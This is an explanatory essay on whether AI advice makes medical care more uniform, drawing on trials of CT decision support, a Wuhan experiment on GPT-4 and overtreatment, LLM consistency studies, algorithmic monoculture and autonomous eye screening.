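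Shared testing would reduce the cost. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare* describes the central service the London researchers want, which would host approved algorithms and let every screening centre upload its photographs. A small clinic would then benefit from a test on 200,000 visits that it could never run itself. The central test would not reveal a clinic's faulty camera or badly lit room, but the clinic could spot these at almost no cost by counting how many of its photographs the software rejects.

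## Is more uniform care better care?

Even a tool that worked equally well everywhere would help patients only if the differences it removed were bad ones. If two doctors treat the same illness differently because one knows less, good advice can supply the missing knowledge. Advice helps less when a doctor knows the right treatment but chooses another out of habit, for more money, or for fear of a lawsuit. Where patients want different things, making their care more alike can make it worse.

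### Knowledge, habit and fear

HealthExec's *85% of physicians* reports a survey in which 2,106 American physicians judged about a fifth of medical care unnecessary, including a quarter of tests, and named fear of malpractice suits as the top reason. Doctors may find that easier to admit than a financial motive, so the ranking may understate the role of income. In *Ordering of computed tomography scans for head and cervical spine*, 21 emergency doctors described other influences on their decisions, such as support at work and the reliability of the patient's information. A doctor whose patient is too confused to describe the accident has good reason to scan, so some variation in scanning is warranted.

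In the economists' model of diagnosis, better information reduces the effect of fees on treatment decisions. When a doctor's diagnostic skill is twice as high, the same fee moves the treatment threshold only a quarter as far, though a large enough fee still outweighs any information.

Doctors order emergency CT scans at different rates, even though validated rules exist for deciding which patients with a head injury or a suspected clot in the lung need one. Researchers in two studies put such rules on doctors' screens. The tools applied fixed rules and did not learn from data, so the results concern how doctors respond to advice, not how good AI is.

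*Embedded Clinical Decision Support in Electronic Health Record* (Bookman, West and colleagues, 2017) covered about 235,000 patients at five centres. After the decision support tools were introduced, head scans fell by 10% and neck scans by 6%, while scans for lung clots did not change significantly. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the doctors who had ordered the most scans cut back on all three types, average users did not change, and those who had ordered the fewest began to order more neck and lung scans.

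Variation between doctors appears to have narrowed, but regression to the mean could explain much of that convergence. It cannot explain the overall fall in scans.

*Decision support for computed tomography in the emergency department*, a Calgary trial, randomly gave 225 emergency doctors at five Canadian sites a tool for either head injuries or lung clots, so each group served as the control for the other. Over the next year, doctors with the head-injury tool scanned 39.8% of head-injury patients and the others scanned 42.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups ordered lung scans for 6.2% of the relevant patients.

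The Calgary researchers also checked whether doctors who ordered many head scans had cut back while those who ordered few had ordered more, an effect the average would have hidden. They found no convergence. The standard deviation of doctors' scan rates was 43% of the mean before the trial and 46% during it.

Part of the explanation is that doctors could ignore the tools, and they engaged with them only 38% of the time for head injuries and 45% for lung clots. The software also appeared after the doctor had decided to order a test. And Calgary had fewer unnecessary scans to cut, since 17.7% of its lung scans found a clot, compared with 6.3% in a large American sample.

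Giving doctors feedback on their own habits may work better than telling them the rule. AuntMinnie's *Feedback helps docs adhere to CT imaging guidelines* describes a 2015 study in which inappropriate lung scans fell by more than a third among doctors who had decision support and regular reports on their ordering, but did not fall among those without the reports. However, the Calgary doctors also received quarterly reports comparing them with their peers, so feedback does not always work.

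### When a second drug pays

Wang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, tested the effects of knowledge and money in the same experiment. They gave 120 medical students in Wuhan, China, 20 exam questions, each describing a patient and listing five drug treatments. The students knew that only one was right but could choose two, so a second drug was always overtreatment.

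Each answer also earned a donation to a children's cancer charity, which stood in for the patient's health. The charity received 8 yuan for the right drug alone, 6 for the right drug plus a wrong one, 2 for one wrong drug and nothing for two. The students' own pay depended on their group:

- With flat pay, students earned 3 yuan per question whatever they chose.
- With pay per drug, they earned 2 yuan for one drug and 4 for two.
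- With aligned pay, they earned 6 yuan for the right drug alone, and their pay fell in step with the charity's.

The students answered each question, read GPT-4's recommendation and reasons, then answered again. GPT-4 was right on about 74% of the questions in the exam bank.

| Pay | Chose two drugs: alone → with AI | Included the right drug: alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 24.3% → 16.0% | 56.3% → 77.3% |
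| Per drug | 58.1% → 42.9% | 67.3% → 82.5% |
| Aligned | 26.0% → 9.8% | 66.1% → 77.5% |

In this experiment, GPT-4's advice reduced overtreatment (adding a wrong drug) in every group of students, but most of the effect of payment remained. The gap in overtreatment between pay per drug and flat pay shrank from 34 percentage points to 27, and the gap between pay per drug and aligned pay stayed at about 32 or 33. Accuracy, meaning how often students found the right drug, differed by 10 points between flat and aligned pay without the advice and by almost nothing with it.

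Wang and colleagues attribute 57% of the overtreatment in the pay-per-drug group to the fee, meaning that this share would disappear if those students chose two drugs as rarely as the others did. A larger or smaller fee would have given a different figure.

The researchers then ran the experiment with 196 practising doctors at a Wuhan hospital and published the results in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2025. According to the trial's registration, also called *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024), the design was stronger because it assigned some doctors to work with AI and others without, so nobody could give a better second answer just from having already thought about the question. Doctors answered questions both in their own specialty and in an unfamiliar one.

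AI reduced overtreatment by between 10.9 and 25.7 percentage points, depending on how the doctors were paid. The fall was largest under flat pay, at about 80%, and smaller when doctors earned more for prescribing a second drug. Doctors also followed the advice more readily in fields they knew less well, as one would expect if the AI worked by filling gaps in their knowledge.

In the published paper, signs of limited knowledge explained more of the students' overtreatment than money did, and defensive medicine explained less than either. This result conflicts with the 57% estimate, probably because the methods differ. It also conflicts with the American survey, but the students could not be sued over their exam answers. The experiment is stronger evidence that advice and payment have separate effects than of how much each matters in a hospital.

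### Patients who want different things

The questions in Wuhan each had one right answer, but many real decisions do not, and for those a model can remove differences in judgement without improving anyone's care. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested 12 LLMs on clinical decisions, repeating each one ten times, and measured disagreement on a scale from 0 (the same decision every time) to 1 (an even split). Eleven of the models scored 0 on their typical case. A panel of physicians scored 0.855, which corresponds to a split of about 72% to 28%.

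If every doctor consulted the same model, a patient would find it harder to get a different opinion. But disagreement between doctors often reflects their own preferences rather than their patients'. The models adjusted their recommendations when details relevant to values changed. The advice may therefore fit the patient if the doctor tells the model what the patient wants. Otherwise, the doctor will get the model's default.

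Uniform recommendations may not suit every patient. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI advice to the teams of specialists who plan cancer treatment, found that the software often followed guidelines even when something about the patient ruled out the recommended treatment. In one study it covers, AI consistently chose more aggressive treatment than the human teams, who more often took quality of life into account. *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* describes a related problem called clinical tropism, in which software reproduces the routines and priorities of the hospitals that supplied its data. A tool trained on one region's data could spread that region's habits to others and make them look like medical knowledge.

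In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) found that LLMs gave more uniform answers than physicians but shared a blind spot. They asked seven LLMs to play 137 family doctors and internists, and compared their answers with those of 137 real physicians who took the same survey in 2017. The survey asked which preventive services they would discuss with two invented patients. For the first patient, on a short visit, the typical standard deviation of the ratings on a five-point scale was 0.55 for the LLMs and 1.39 for the physicians.

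Several LLMs also chose services that would add more years of life per choice than those the physicians chose. But physicians disagreed about whether to discuss diet, exercise or weight in short visits, and 38% of them were likely to do so, compared with 8.8% of the LLM-simulated doctors. Real doctors already give this advice less often than its benefits justify. If they all followed the LLMs, their advice would vary less, but fewer patients would get it.

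### One mistake in a hundred clinics

Suppose 100 clinics each see one patient with each of ten diseases. Without a tool, every clinic has an 80% chance of diagnosing any patient correctly, and the clinics' errors are independent. They all then adopt a tool that always recognises eight of the diseases and never recognises the other two. If clinicians always follow it, they still diagnose 80% of patients correctly.

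| Who decides | Eight diseases the tool recognises | Two diseases it misses | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Clinicians who always follow the tool | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Clinicians who follow it about as often as Chanda's dermatology doctors did | 93% | 52% | 85% |

With the tool, every clinic diagnoses exactly eight patients correctly, so the clinics look identical. Without it, about a third of them would have fallen below eight by luck alone. But the errors now all fall on the same 200 patients, who would be misdiagnosed at any clinic, so a second opinion cannot help them. If every patient visited two clinics, 20% would be misdiagnosed at both, compared with 4% when the clinics' errors were independent.

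Shared errors are also harder to notice. If 80 of 100 clinics recognise a disease, the 20 that miss it stand out, but if all 100 miss it, none stands out.

Clinicians do not always follow a tool's advice. The last row of the table shows the result if they accept 64% of its corrections and 35% of its wrong advice, as in the study by Chanda and colleagues. Overall accuracy rises, but for patients with the two diseases the tool misses, the chance of a correct diagnosis falls from 80% to about 52%. The example overstates unaided doctors' accuracy on these diseases, because doctors often miss the same hard cases.

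Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one system by many decision-makers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off than independent, noisier judgements would. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that this outcome is not inevitable, because people can improve a shared system, for instance by combining several models. The paper leaves medicine to future work, but its argument fits the example. Updating the tool to recognise one of the missing diseases would help patients in all 100 clinics at once, and would be much easier than retraining 100 clinicians.

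Combining models helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different LLMs agree with each other more often than they are correct, especially larger models and models from the same company. Buying from several suppliers would therefore protect patients less than the number of suppliers suggests.

A shared system can also repeat a slant that is not strictly an error. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients at a large public hospital in China a chatbot to consult before their appointment, across more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers link this to the developers' fear of liability, because a drug recommendation that goes wrong could bring a lawsuit,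 whereas an unnecessary test carries no such risk.

Only 17% of the patients used the chatbot, but offering it lowered the share who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. Prescriptions fell more among the doctors who prescribed most, so the chatbot probably made doctors' prescribing more alike for these patients. It had little effect among doctors who insisted on their own authority. The experiment could not show whether patients were better off overall. The missing prescriptions may have included both unnecessary antibiotics and useful drugs.

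### Does the same question get the same answer?

An LLM that gives different answers to the same case would avoid some shared errors but add a new source of variation. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* tested four LLMs on 107 cases of liver, pancreatic and bile duct cancer, running each case four times per model. On average, the later answers differed from the first in 12.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% for GPT-5.2, 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.2% for GPT-4o. Gemini was the most consistent, but its first answers matched the decisions of the hospital's cancer team in 67.3% of cases, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4o, the least consistent model. That difference could be chance.

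Earlier results varied even more. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* describes a breast cancer study in which only 32% of ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent when repeated, and a head and neck cancer study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet never changed its answer.

Asking a model the same question again can expose some of its mistakes. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, three models rated the severity of gum disease in 105 patients in three separate sessions. In 12 cases, only two of Claude's three answers matched, and that majority answer was wrong in 7 of them. In 92 cases, all three answers matched, and 7 of those were wrong too. Repeating the question would not have caught the errors in this second group. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found a more extreme case in Gemma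 2, a small model that a poorly equipped clinic might be able to run itself. It was the most consistent model tested and the least accurate, at 33% to 43.5%.

The wording of a patient's description also matters, and it seems to affect doctors less than LLMs. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, asked ten physicians and five LLMs whether patients could look after themselves, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions in more emotional or colloquial language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points.

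Rewriting the cases might have changed their medical content, so Gourabathina and colleagues also looked only at cases where most physicians gave the same answer before and after. The physicians' accuracy changed by less than a point when tone or gender was changed. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points, and a smaller DeepSeek model's fell by 14.2. These are older models, but the way a patient speaks, which may depend on education or culture, is a poor reason for different care.

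Loaded questions have a smaller effect. In *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), pairs of answers about a treatment pointed in the same direction 76.2% of the time at baseline and 72.0% of the time when the wording was loaded, so most of the disagreement was already present at baseline.

Rival products can also disagree. *Guideline Concordance of Antibiotic Recommendations From Large Language Models in Dentistry* reports that, for a wisdom-tooth infection with fever or similar symptoms, Gemini recommended amoxicillin when asked in English and co-amoxiclav, a broader antibiotic, when asked in Georgian. Claude, asked in Georgian, suggested amoxicillin with metronidazole. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), pairs of models gave the same answer to clinical questions about 81% of the time, but the medical concepts behind their answers barely overlapped. Agreement between two products is therefore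 weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it seems.

These inconsistencies affect variation in care in different ways. If a model changes its answer at random, patients everywhere face the same risk, and no clinic is reliably worse than another. Sensitivity to language or tone can widen gaps between groups of patients. Differences between products create gaps between the clinics that use them, which last until a clinic switches products or a supplier changes its model.

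### Tools that act without a clinician

If a tool makes the decision itself, differences between clinicians no longer affect that decision. In the simple model's example, a tool that is right 80% of the time halves the gap between two clinicians when it advises them and removes it when it decides alone. But if the tool decided alone, patients whose clinician is right more often than the tool would be worse off.

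Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI working alone may soon give better care than doctors who use it. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the argument relies partly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, in medicine and other fields. Where AI alone outperformed people alone, people and AI together did worse than AI alone. The *JAMA* essay acknowledges that most of the medical evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of its four authors have interests in AI companies, including one who has invested in OpenAI.

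Autonomous eye screening already works this way in some clinics, but differences would remain between clinics that use different products. The products compared in London gave very different numbers of false alarms. Without a human to check the flagged photographs, two clinics with similar patients could send very different numbers of healthy people to a specialist. Missed disease is more dangerous than a false alarm, and the tools tested in India also varied widely in how many cases they caught. If an autonomous tool wrongly cleared a patient, there would be no second reader to catch the error.

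Access to autonomous screening would still vary, because a clinic needs a camera, usable photographs and somewhere to send patients who screen positive. Screening could help most where there are no specialists to read the images, but those places may also have nobody to treat the disease.

The way doctors are paid, which shaped prescribing in Wuhan, could also affect how much human checking of AI remains. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) presents a theoretical model of rules that require professionals to review AI's work. If professionals earn a fee for each review, they gain from rules that require more reviews than patients would choose to buy. Under a fixed payment per case, an extra review takes time and earns them nothing, so their influence pushes the requirement below the level best for patients. Two health systems with the same software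 could therefore supervise it very differently if they pay their doctors differently.
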